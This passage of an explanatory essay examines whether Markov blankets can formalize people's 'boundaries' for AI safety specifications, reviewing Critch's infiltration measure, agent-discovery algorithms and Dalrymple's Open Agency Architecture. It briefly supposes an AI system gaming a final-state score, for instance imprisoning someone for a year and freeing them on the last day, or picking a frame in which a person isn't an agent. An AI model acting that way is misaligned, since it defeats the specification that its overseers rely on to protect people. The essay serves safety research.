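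Demski considered solving this by building a model with a variable for each moment of the agent's life, wherever the agent is. But the modeller would first have to know what the agent is, so a Markov blanket would no longer be needed to identify it.

### Variables that follow the walker

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski was using too narrow a notion of a Markov blanket. Wentworth called a set of nodes in a given network a "structural" blanket. More generally, a blanket is any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent once we know its value, and we may have to compute it from the whole model. Both "the tune on whichever square is occupied" and "the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is" are legitimate variables.

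This removes the false alarm. If V is the walker's tune and E is her position, infiltration is zero at every step, because the tune never changes and her position does not help predict it.

Demski accepted the point and added a note to the post. The argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to an underlying causal model. It still supports the narrower conclusion that no fixed set of places and times can be the boundary of something that moves unpredictably. Garrabrant had already made a similar complaint in the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where he wanted to treat the viscera, boundary and environment as features of the world rather than as sets of physical nodes. His own mathematical framework for features, finite factored sets, could not yet represent the direction in which information flows.

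Critch's definition arguably allowed for moving variables from the start. Its four pieces are functions of the complete state of the world, and Critch says they needn't be distinct regions of space. A commenter pointed this out to Demski, who suspected it would amount to the same thing as Wentworth's proposal.

Two difficulties remain, and the first is how to find the agent. Wentworth had expected more resistance from Demski, so he raised an objection himself. If we don't know where the agent will be, he argued, we presumably don't know which function of the variables is the blanket, so the simplest version of the theory lacks a piece about "where the agent is". Demski disagreed, since someone can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski's point holds for the definition, but an AI system has to compute these variables from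 cameras and other sensors, so it must work out where the agent is. This is easy with one walker. But if two walkers humming the same tune meet on a square and leave in opposite directions, the contents of the squares don't show which is which.

The second difficulty, which Demski noted, is that variables of this kind don't automatically inherit causal properties from the physical model. Critch needs those properties to speak of inputs and outputs. For example, "lower her skin temperature to 30 degrees" could mean cooling her skin or moving her somewhere cold, and these have different consequences. One commenter suggested accepting a high-level variable only if every intervention on it corresponds to an intervention on the detailed model.

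Critch's definition requires each combination of V, A, P and E to correspond to exactly one state of the world, so that changing E while leaving the other three alone has a definite meaning. The walker meets this requirement because her five positions and two tunes make ten combinations, and the world has ten states. Movement by itself is therefore compatible with the definition.

Carrying her off in her sleep counts as infiltration if her position belongs to A, the features she mainly controls, but not if it belongs to E. However, if her position belongs to A, riding a train also counts as infiltration.

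### Meals, birth and gradual death

The one-to-one correspondence that helps with movement causes a problem when a body exchanges matter with its surroundings. Suppose a world contains only a cell and a crumb. The crumb is either inside the cell or outside it, so the world has two states. If V records whether there is a crumb inside and E records whether there is one outside, two of the four combinations (two crumbs, or none) are impossible. Critch's definition doesn't allow impossible combinations, so V and E can't both track the crumb.

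The same problem arises whenever a person eats or breathes. A designer could assign all the atoms to E and use V only for patterns, such as a person's memories and intentions, but a broken arm might then count as a change in the environment.

Birth raises the crumb problem on a larger scale, because all the material of an adult body was once somewhere else. V also needs a value for the time before the person exists. We could add "not yet conceived", but the matter that will later make up the person would then have to be in E, so not every state of E could be combined with every state of V.

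A commenter on Part 3a raised a different worry about birth. A baby grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, so one might say it has none just before conception and full boundaries at age 10, 15, or 20. A dying person may lose agency over several years. The commenter asked how a theory of boundaries should describe either process.

Critch's measures come in degrees, so they don't require a sudden start or finish. But they may not match what the commenter had in mind. If we count the umbilical cord as part of a foetus's passive boundary, infiltration could be low long before birth. A person in a coma is easier to predict than a healthy one, so a simple decision rule might describe a person better as their agency fades. The law sets thresholds for such cases, such as an age of majority and criteria for brain death, and somebody would have to set thresholds for an AI system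 to use too.

### Boundaries without a common clock

Critch's definition also assumes a single timeline. Garrabrant often complains about models in which a thing persists along one timeline, and he thought the problem especially serious here because, in his view, time and boundaries are both mostly about screening-off. Given the present, the future is independent of the past, just as the inside of a body is roughly independent of the outside given the skin. A definition that starts with a timeline therefore assumes one kind of screening-off to define another. Critch thanked him for the comments but didn't respond to this one.

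The clock causes practical trouble when a system is spread out. Suppose someone on Earth operates a machine on Mars. A signal takes at least three minutes to get there, so for any event on Earth there is a period of at least six minutes on Mars when nothing there can affect that event or be affected by it. A single clock still puts everything that happens on Mars in that period before, after or at the same time as the event on Earth. According to special relativity, observers who move differently can put them in different, equally valid orders.

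Dalrymple's partial order avoids this choice by leaving two events unordered when neither can influence the other. We could then define a violation as a chain of influence that runs from an event outside a person to an event inside without passing through an event at the boundary. This definition needs no clock, but it doesn't measure how large the violation is. Infiltration compares one tick with the next, so it would need a new formula to work without a clock.

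For skin, using a partial order of events instead of a clock makes little difference. A touch on the toe takes a few hundredths of a second to reach the brain, so "the state of the whole person now" combines events that haven't affected each other yet, but a model with steps of about a second can ignore this. A partial order looks more useful for birth and death. A clock-based definition needs a value of V at every tick, even centuries before the person's birth. In a partial order, a person could be a limited collection of events, with no variable needed to represent them before the first event or after the last. Somebody would still have to decide which events in a pregnancy or a slow death belong to the collection.

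### Does a blanket belong to the world or to a model?

All of these repairs still require a modeller to choose the variables. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this is unavoidable, because a Markov blanket is part of a model and people are wrong to treat it as a thing in the world. They are criticising the literature on Friston's free energy principle, but their argument also applies to any attempt to discover people's boundaries by looking for Markov blankets.

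Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 for reasoning with networks of probabilities. In one version of a textbook example, a house alarm responds to movement, which a burglar or the neighbour's cat might cause. Power surges can also set it off. The Markov blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs there because, once the alarm has gone off, learning of a surge makes movement less likely. The blanket is a list of what to consult when estimating whether something moved, not a physical boundary around the movement.

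Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Pearl blanket" and contrast it with a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. They trace the change in meaning to a simulation Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a "primordial soup" and form a clump. To find a boundary, Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, chose the eight most densely connected as the inside, and worked out their Markov blanket. In a picture of the clump, the blanket particles surround the inner ones like a cell membrane.

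Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the forces in the simulation act mostly at short range. They also note that Friston counted electrochemical influences but left out the Newtonian forces between the particles, without explaining why. Most importantly, the internal nodes have to be chosen before the blanket can be computed, so the blanket doesn't determine what is inside. In a 20-variable network of their own, they show that calling a different node "internal" produces a different blanket.

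Part of this criticism applies less to Critch, because W is the complete state of the world rather than a simplified model of it. But no AI system will have a complete description of the world, so any specification that engineers can use will refer to a simplified model. Two systems with different models could then protect different boundaries around the same person.

### The replies to Bruineberg and colleagues

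The journal published 35 commentaries with the article, and Bruineberg and colleagues replied to them. Maxwell Ramstead, who has often worked with Friston, argued that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different modelling contexts. Friston agreed that they are the same, but said that the free energy principle uses them ontologically, as claims about what exists. He added that there are many ways to carve nature at its joints. Bruineberg and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers in the field had not settled what they were claiming.

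*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposed a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Bruineberg and colleagues were sympathetic, though they pointed out that a modelling tool can identify real features of the world. The philosopher Wanja Wiese argued that many theories of mind assume a boundary between a system and its environment, and that none of them derives it from neutral premises, so the free energy principle is no worse off. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of mind, but it helps a safety specification less, because a specification has to state where the boundary is.

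A specification could work even if Markov blankets aren't real. A property line is a feature of a map, and a court can still decide whether a fence crosses it, as long as everyone uses the same map. Similarly, people would have to agree on how to map the blankets before they could use the specification.

Some of the commentaries objected that a system's inside and the outside world may not be independent given its present boundary. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl gave the example of a friend who hands you a phone number on a piece of paper. You memorise the number and put the paper in a box. Your memory and the paper now agree, but nothing you currently see or do contains the number. Under mild assumptions, your inside and the outside world would be independent given the whole history of what you have sensed and done. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium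 systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, similarly argue that blankets are highly unusual in living systems, whose parts influence each other in loops and which stay far from equilibrium.

Critch's measures pass the phone-number test because they concern the next moment and treat the person's present internal state as known. The person's memory already predicts what they will remember a second later, so the paper in the box adds nothing to the prediction. If the measures had required the inside and outside to be independent at a single moment, everything the person knew about the world but wasn't currently perceiving would have counted as a leak.

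### Organisms that rebuild their own boundaries

The philosopher Kathryn Nave thinks the argument about maps and reality misses a more serious problem. In her commentary, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), she argues that living things, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries. Friston's standard example of a Markov blanket is a cell membrane, and he used to contrast it with a candle flame, which he said could not have a blanket because its particles are always changing. But the particles of a membrane change too. One slime mould replaces its whole membrane in roughly 4 to 10 minutes, and most of the cells on the surface of human skin are replaced within a couple of months.

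If the variables describe particular particles, the blanket disappears long before the organism does. A defender of the blanket approach can choose variables that describe the organism's form rather than its material. Nave replies that someone then has to identify this form while the material keeps changing, and that it isn't clear what the blanket adds once they have. Demski made the same complaint about models that already contain a node for the agent.

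This may well be decisive for a theory of life, but a safety specification doesn't have to explain what makes a cell alive. If doctors, lawyers or a separate algorithm have already identified a person's body, infiltration can still measure how much gets into it by the wrong route.

Nave's other point, that an organism's structure depends on its activity, is harder to set aside. When two coupled pendulums run down, the beam connecting them remains and they will interact again if pushed, whereas an organism whose activity stops loses its structure too. Critch's condition that a living system makes decisions which preserve its own boundary captures some of this, but a person's skin mostly renews itself without any decisions. An AI system could damage this process, for instance by depriving someone of food, long before the skin let anything through, and a specification that covered only leaks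 would not be violated until then.

### Blankets that move with the flame

Beck and Ramstead (2025) reply directly to the objection about flames and organisms in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They regard it as a misconception that arose because earlier work tied each blanket to fixed components. They define a blanket as a set that can change over time, provided that it keeps the inside and outside conditionally independent. A further condition on how the blanket behaves makes it the boundary of a particular kind of object.

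Their simplest example is a flame burning along a fuse. The boundary is the point between the burned and unburned parts where the temperature equals the ignition temperature. This point moves along the fuse and consists of different material at every moment, but it is always the same kind of boundary. The burned and unburned parts are independent given the boundary's whole path through time. Conditioning on the whole path also solves the problem of the phone number in the box.

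For more complicated objects, each particle or location is labelled internal, boundary or environment at each moment. Labels can change, but never directly between internal and environment. The crumb from the earlier example would start as environment, become boundary as the cell took it in, and end up as internal. Separate variables describe the collective state of each group, so matter doesn't have to be permanently assigned to one group.

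Allowing blankets to move makes it harder to choose a boundary, because every element already has a Markov blanket at every moment and movement adds vastly more of them. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They say that a good label is useful for prediction and compression and needn't have any metaphysical significance, which concedes much of what Bruineberg and colleagues wanted. Under this principle, what counts as an object depends on which description is simplest. The simplest description of a packed stadium might treat the crowd as one object, so a specification that protected the crowd could fail to protect the people in it.

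Beck and Ramstead tested the idea on simulations. After training on 200 simulated flames, their algorithm labelled the flame as an object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. When one flame went out, its label disappeared, so the method can represent something that ceases to exist. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse on the algorithm's measure of fit. For Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a ball swings into a row of hanging balls and the ball at the far end swings out, the algorithm found two solutions. In one, the object is whichever balls are moving. In the other, the stationary balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

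The closest test to birth and growth was a simulated cell that formed out of a disordered mass of particles. The algorithm assigned the new membrane to a separate object. When the membrane later grew rotating, tail-like structures, the algorithm gave it a different label, and it did the same for the nucleus when it tightened. Several particles between the membrane and the nucleus kept switching from one object to another. These labels mark a change of type, so they don't show that it was the same cell throughout. A system that used this method to protect people would need a further rule to recognise a child and the adult they become as one person.

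Beck and Ramstead write that the current version also "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It uses linear equations, so it treats more complicated behaviour as noise, and without new observations its labels soon become uniformly uncertain. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a specification has to rule out a plan's future violations before there is anything to observe. Beck and Ramstead intend to fix both problems with a richer family of models.

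## Finding agents and their boundaries in data

A specification that protects people's boundaries works only if the world model shows where the people are. Developers could build the model themselves and label the people in it, or run an algorithm that searches data for anything that behaves like an agent.

Dalrymple leans towards having people label the boundaries. In his dialogue with Lakin, his main plan is for humans to help choose the model's ontology, the kinds of things it contains. The underlying model could use a neutral language of cause and effect, and someone could later label the entities that have boundaries, as a layer of interpretation.

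Dalrymple was also considering making boundaries a primitive concept of the modelling language. An AI system that described the world in terms of bounded things would be more likely to include people among them. It might also cope better with several scales at once, as when engineers approximate a flowing liquid by dividing it into cells and tracking the net flow across each cell's boundary. Injunctions about boundaries might be easier to write. But many of these boundaries, such as those between cells of water, would not need protection.

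Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, argues for searching data for agents instead of assuming where they are. Anyone who names a variable "player1_position" has already assumed that it belongs to player 1. Such assumptions usually work because our intuitions about agents are good, but people have seen intent in nature where there was none, and they could overlook an AI system spread over many computers. The argument is stronger for unfamiliar AI systems than for people, whom we can already recognise.

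Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI system might locate people by causal discovery, or working out what causes what from data or experiments. The post cites a method from the Causal Incentives group. Lakin had asked a member of the group whether the method could find agents in the real world, and remembered the answer as "yeah possibly".

### Agents as systems that would adapt

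That method comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

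Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

An ordinary causal diagram of this has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The method adds a "mechanism" variable for each one, which describes how its value comes about. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the one for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Experimenters then change the mechanisms and give the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

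1. They lower the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. Choosing right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to left.
2. They put the cheese back and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. It switches again.
3. They hand out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
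4. They make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It stops responding to the location of the cheese too, so it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

The algorithm uses these results to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as a utility (something an agent wants for its own sake), and to assign both to one agent. It correctly finds no agent when given a plain chain of causes.

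A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling device, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, in the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer adapts.

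This definition doesn't pick out the beings that Dalrymple wants to protect. A price-setting firm qualifies easily, whereas a newborn baby or a person in a coma might not. The algorithm also returns decisions and utilities rather than an inside and an outside. The information available to a decision resembles Critch's passive boundary and the decision resembles his active boundary, but the algorithm represents everything in between, including the person's organs and brain, only as a decision rule.

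### The experiments that the method requires

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent has its own utilities, and its decisions can affect them.
- Agents always choose optimally, whatever the experimenters change.
- An agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
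- Only decision rules adapt for the sake of consequences.
- Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way they like.

Under weaker conditions the algorithm can still find decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

The assumption about separate utilities fails in assistance games, which matter for safety. In these games, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. The algorithm assigns all of their decisions to a single agent, so the model would have no boundary between a user and an AI assistant that fully shared the user's goals. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this in later work.

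The assumption about experiments is the most demanding. The mouse's world has six variables, including the mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs. The basic procedure tests each pair while holding the other four variables fixed. A model with 100 ordinary variables and their mechanisms would have 39,800 pairs. Faster procedures exist, but they usually require further assumptions.

Holding a person's decision rule fixed also raises an ethical problem, because an experimenter would have to dictate how that person acts in every situation. This would violate the person's boundary far more completely than most of the actions a specification would forbid. Kenton and colleagues suggest using software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. But a simulated person reacts only as programmed, so the simulation would already have to model correctly how people respond to changes nobody has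 tried.

AI systems also have trouble choosing the right experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tested them on finding causes by experimenting in simulated environments. With 6 variables, they left an average of 4.6 possible causes unresolved, and with 18 variables they left 8.5. Among those they resolved, they identified just under half of the true causes in both cases. They usually reached the right conclusion when the researchers supplied the right evidence, so their main weakness was in getting that evidence.

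*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The algorithm also assumes that the agent's utility is among the variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the utility is missing, the algorithm labels its causes as utilities instead. In the mouse example, if the model left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to like the right-hand square itself.

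### Searching recordings for agents

Zarncke's program searches recorded data for agents, without experiments. The data come from a simulation in which a chosen number of simple controllers share an environment, with every variable recorded over time. The program discards variables that hardly change, groups the rest by how much information they share, and tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If a test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into perceptions, actions and internal states.

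Zarncke reports lessons from these runs rather than success rates. Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one. Variables that rarely changed ended up in the wrong class, so Zarncke rewrote the simulated controllers to change state more often. Agents that did exactly the same thing also merged. For example, solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way count as one agent, because each panel's variables predict the other panels' variables as well as its own.

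All three problems would affect people. A couple who share a kitchen interact all day, and the variables that matter most in an injury may change only once in a lifetime. The method also needs to observe an agent's internal variables, which Zarncke says is impossible for humans but may be possible for powerful AI systems. It therefore looks more useful for detecting AI agents than for finding the people they might harm. This fits the project's 2026 aims, which, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page, include giving regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what the designers say.

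Beck and Ramstead also worked from recordings of simulations, using their method for detecting moving blankets. Their Newton's cradle had five balls. For the burning fuse, they recorded temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places and 800 moments. For the simulated cell, they allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each dataset and kept the run with the best score on a measure that rewards both fit and simplicity.

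They also judged success by agreement with human intuition. An older method based on fixed blankets labelled the middle ball of the cradle as the object no matter how many balls were swinging, so the new labels are clearly an improvement. But intuition can't confirm a boundary that people would otherwise have missed, and Zarncke wants a search to find such boundaries.

Beck and Ramstead's method can also label something as an object when few people would call it one. They tried it on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one centre for a while and then moves to another. The algorithm labelled the point as an object when it was near the left centre and as environment when it was near the right. Beck and Ramstead reasonably interpret this as a change of phase, but a specification that protected "objects" in this sense would protect the point only while it was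 near the left centre.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extended the method to product design by adding requirements that the boundary must help to satisfy. The data describe simulated cups, each divided into 30 nodes, with seven measurements per node at 50 moments. When the data were almost uniform across the cup, the requirements for an espresso cup gave a boundary of six nodes and those for a travel mug gave three, in all five runs of each. The requirements still changed the boundary when the data were more informative. For one double-walled cup, the espresso requirements most often gave a boundary of three nodes and the travel requirements gave 21.

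Possati presents these results as an illustration of the theory rather than an empirical validation. Choosing boundaries to suit a purpose, as a designer might when defining the surface of a cup, would be dangerous in a safety specification. A developer who required a system to be both safe and useful could end up with whichever boundaries made those two requirements easiest to reconcile.

### Telling identical copies apart

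Zarncke considered adding interventions to the program but left them out of the first version. They would help with the solar panels, since shading one panel doesn't affect the rest. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) builds a theory of individuals on this idea. Two exact copies contain the same information, so comparing their contents can't tell them apart, but someone can disturb one and see whether the other changes.

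The theory applies to cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. Roughly, a later region descends from an earlier one if a short program can locate the later region and its contents show how the earlier one was disturbed. Two lines of descent are separate individuals if one contains almost no information about disturbances to the other.

Doubrovinski applies this to the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four individuals within q steps, one moving in each direction. Doubrovinski proved this for squares of any size, and also searched by computer for 4 × 4 windows that contain enough information to reconstruct a 4 × 4 original. There were four such windows at ten of the twelve times examined and sixteen at the other two. Proofs and exact calculations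 are much more rigorous than intuition, but they require complete knowledge of the world's rule.

The theory also includes something like a boundary. A region is autonomous if disturbances inside it are fully preserved in some later region, while disturbances in the surrounding ring of cells have almost no effect there. For the 4 × 4 square and a ring one cell wide, the ring's influence on the eastern copy was zero after 8, 16, 24 and 32 steps but as high as 12 bits at other times. Every other 4 × 4 square in the grid gets the same scores, whatever pattern it contains, so autonomy can't single out any individual under this rule.

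Doubrovinski explains why a better test is hard to build. If the membrane consists of ordinary cells, a random disturbance will almost certainly break it. If the rule makes the membrane unbreakable, the enclosed regions are obvious from the rule alone, leaving nothing to discover. A real test would need a membrane that repairs itself after a disturbance, as a living cell's membrane does.

### From a simulated fuse to a person

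All of these methods start from variables that somebody has chosen, but the raw data from a real room might be the brightness of millions of pixels. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that experimenters know how to measure and change, and warn that the level of detail may determine whether the algorithm finds an agent.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we can't decide whether something is an agent without first choosing a boundary, a set of causal variables, a test for whether it has a goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. If that is right, a test for agency can't also discover the boundary, because the boundary has to be chosen before the test can be run. A later measure of agency, in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), accordingly leaves the boundary and the scale to the experimenter.

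*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It looks instead for a distinctive way of processing information that all agents share. People writing a safety specification would have to fix the perspective in advance, because an AI system that could choose its own might choose one in which a person wasn't an agent.

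Even with the right variables, estimating infiltration takes a lot of data. Suppose the inside, boundary and environment have 20 yes-or-no features in total, and we record them once a second. These features have about a million combinations, so it would take at least 12 days to see each one once. With 40 features, it would take about 35,000 years.

Small samples also make boundaries appear to leak when they don't. Two independent variables with 32 equally likely values each have zero mutual information, but if we estimate the probabilities by counting 10,000 observations, we get about 0.07 bits on average. Reducing this error to 0.01 bits takes about 70,000 observations. Statisticians can correct for the error or fit a simplified model instead of counting, as Beck and Ramstead did with linear equations. However, a simplified model can miss the unusual events that a specification is meant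 to prevent.

The number of possible boundaries grows even faster. Possati's 30 nodes can be labelled as inside, boundary or environment in about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways, and the 200 places on the fuse in about 3 × 10⁹⁵ ways at each moment. Beck and Ramstead note that finding even fixed Markov blankets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Zarncke responds that humans can identify agents in complex data, so a specialised algorithm should be able to as well. This is encouraging, but Zarncke also points out that humans learn partly by prodding things to see how they react.

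A successful search would find too many boundaries. A person, for example, contains organs and cells and belongs to families and firms. Doubrovinski's theory is designed to produce nested individuals. Kenton and colleagues meet the same issue in an AI system made up of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them for the actor. A detailed model of this system has two agents and a coarser model has one, and both are accurate.

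We can choose a scale by comparing how much each level of description tells us about causes. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, looks for the scale with the most effective information, which is roughly how much a system's next state reveals about the state an experimenter put it in. Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and it never leaves the eighth. If the experimenter uses each state equally often, the next state reveals about 0.54 bits. If we treat the seven as one state, the system has two states and never leaves either, so the next state reveals a full bit and the coarser description is better by this measure.

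The draft argues that in systems under selection pressure, Markov blankets form naturally at this scale. That might help distinguish a person from a random collection of cells. But Dalrymple agreed that institutions may matter as well as people, so a specification might need several scales rather than a single best one.

Like Critch's definition, these measures can't identify which boundaries deserve protection. A tumour cell has a membrane just as a healthy cell does, and a fraudulent company may adapt to its market as skilfully as an honest one. Somebody has to choose, which favours Dalrymple's plan of labelling, at least for people. Developers could define "person" once and train a system to recognise new cases, instead of labelling every person individually.

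Infiltration could then be used to check the labels. If the surroundings keep predicting changes inside a supposed person that the person's senses don't account for, the label may be wrong, or it may be right and something may be interfering with the person. To distinguish these cases, developers would need measurements from a period when they knew nobody was interfering.

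## The Open Agency Architecture: safety as near-zero boundary violations

Even if a world model shows where every person is, somebody still has to specify what must not happen to them and show that an AI system will comply. Dalrymple's December 2022 draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sketches a way to do both. It aims to use AI to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI system, without causing a catastrophe in the process. Dalrymple accepted that this was a compromise and that people would need something closer to their full values in the long run.

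Suppose the task is to supply a region with clean water, which is one of Dalrymple's own examples. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. People and AI tools turn existing science into a world model of the region's rivers, pumps, chemicals and inhabitants. People review the changes, as programmers do with code.
2. Other AI tools help people write prohibitions in the model's formal language. Some of these tools hunt for loopholes by generating trajectories that obey every prohibition so far but that people would strongly dislike.
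3. A learning algorithm searches for a policy that supplies the water in the model.
4. A model checker, a program that proves statements about how a system can behave, tries to prove limits on how badly the policy could break the prohibitions. AI systems can suggest where to look for a proof, which makes the check cheaper but can't make it wrong.

If several policies pass and stakeholders disagree about them, a bargaining procedure picks one.

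### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

A proof that a policy obeys the prohibitions is worth having only if obeying them keeps people safe. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is Dalrymple's conjecture that a suitable set of prohibitions exists ("deontic" refers to what is required or forbidden). Take any finite trajectory in the world model and a set of features, each of which gives the trajectory a score in (−∞, 0]. A score of 0 means no violation, and worse violations get lower scores. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features for which three claims hold:

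- People can understand the features.
- If all the scores are near 0, existential safety is highly probable, and we can be reasonably confident of this.
- It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the scores to 0 using technology within the reach of science.

It is easy to satisfy two of these claims by giving up the third. A ban on all computers is understandable and might prevent an AI catastrophe, but nobody could enforce it. A rule that no AI system may punch anyone is understandable and feasible, but wouldn't keep humanity safe. A huge neural network trained to recognise catastrophes might be sufficient and feasible, but nobody could understand it.

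The features score whole trajectories because otherwise, as Dalrymple explains in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), the ends could always justify the means. If only the final state counted, an AI system could imprison someone for a year and release them on the last day without lowering the score.

Since the trajectories are finite, "don't kill everyone" is not enough as a feature either. A trajectory can end with everyone alive but already doomed, for example because a machine they can't switch off controls their food supply. The features have to detect this kind of danger before it kills anyone.

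Dalrymple expected to find a property Q, probably a combination of many others, that fits into the following chain, which *Safety First* (2024), a post by Lakin, reproduces:

all principles that humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

The right-hand arrow is the safety claim. The left-hand arrow means that Q requires nothing that ideal morality doesn't also require, so Q could not include a ban on electric light, for instance. Dalrymple thought there was a "vast moral gulf" between the two ends of the chain, with plenty of room for a property much simpler than morality but strong enough to keep people alive.

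### Why boundaries looked like the right features

In *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Lakin gives two reasons for basing a minimal morality on boundaries. Boundaries seem to explain what is wrong with many actions that are otherwise hard to condemn under one rule, and it seems possible to define them as an algorithm. The result would resemble a moral code of duties but would apply to bacteria and nations as well as people. Dalrymple commented that the post described "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency" well, and that anything better would be welcome.

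Boundaries might also keep the specification short. A commenter on Dalrymple's draft objected that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple hoped that boundaries would be a natural abstraction, a concept that very different observers would arrive at because it summarises the world efficiently. If so, the formal version could be "shockingly compact". Dalrymple also pointed out that at least three people had reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. But an error in a specification against extinction has to be found before it causes harm, whereas Google can fix a bug afterwards.

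Dalrymple also wanted a safety property that would still apply as AI tools kept revising the world model, perhaps in terms that people find strange. If a new model described only cells and gases, a rule about lungs would need rewriting, but a rule about causal separation might not, as long as someone again chose which variables lie inside a person.

In August 2022, before the draft, Dalrymple had suggested what such a score might look like. Give each citizen i a boundary score bᵢ, which is 0 if nothing has violated their boundary and negative otherwise, and a resource score rᵢ, which is negative if they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. The overall score is that of the worst-off citizen on either measure:

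U = min over all i of min(bᵢ, rᵢ)

This prevents an AI system from trading one person's injury against small benefits to millions of others. However, if someone's score is already −10 and the system can't change that, it can push everyone else down to −10 without lowering U. Adding up the scores avoids this but makes "near 0" hard to interpret, since a violation of 0.001 for each of eight billion people comes to 8 million. The hypothesis requires every feature to be near 0, so using one feature per person would avoid both problems. The scores could also include violations that other people commit, but Dalrymple's draft would count only the AI system's own effects for an initial period.

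Critch's definition also doesn't give the hypothesis the score it needs for each trajectory, because infiltration is an average over a probability distribution. An obvious fix is to use the quantity being averaged, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the person's next state looks to an observer who also knows the environment.

In the earlier example of a device that takes over from someone's eyes half the time, this quantity is 1 bit when the device disagrees with the eyes and takes over, about 0.42 bits when the two agree, and about −0.58 bits when they disagree but the device doesn't take over. These cases occur in a quarter, a half and a quarter of all seconds, so the average is the 0.311 bits found before. But the individual values can be positive or negative, so they can't serve directly as features whose best possible score is 0. A specification could limit infiltration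 itself, as a condition on probabilities, but Dalrymple didn't state the hypothesis in that form.

### The worst case over a credal set

The hypothesis also depends on the world model, and nobody will know all of its probabilities exactly. Dalrymple would therefore use a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions (convex means any mixture of two members is also a member). A policy passes only if it meets the specification under every distribution in the set. Dalrymple calls such models "infra-Bayesian", after a mathematical theory that extends ordinary probability in this way.

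For example, the braking cart in the corridor had to keep its chance of reaching the person below 0.001. If the brakes slip with probability s each second, instead of exactly 0.01, this chance is 0.81s². If the engineers know only that s is between 0.005 and 0.03, the worst case is s = 0.03, which gives about 0.0007, so the cart meets the requirement.

Now suppose the engineers can't rule out a worn brake with s = 0.1. An engineer using ordinary probabilities might consider this 1% likely and otherwise expect s = 0.01. The average risk is then about 0.00016, and the cart passes. With a credal set that runs from 0.01 to 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.0081, so the cart fails. The engineers have to agree on whether to include the worn brake in the set, but not on how likely it is.

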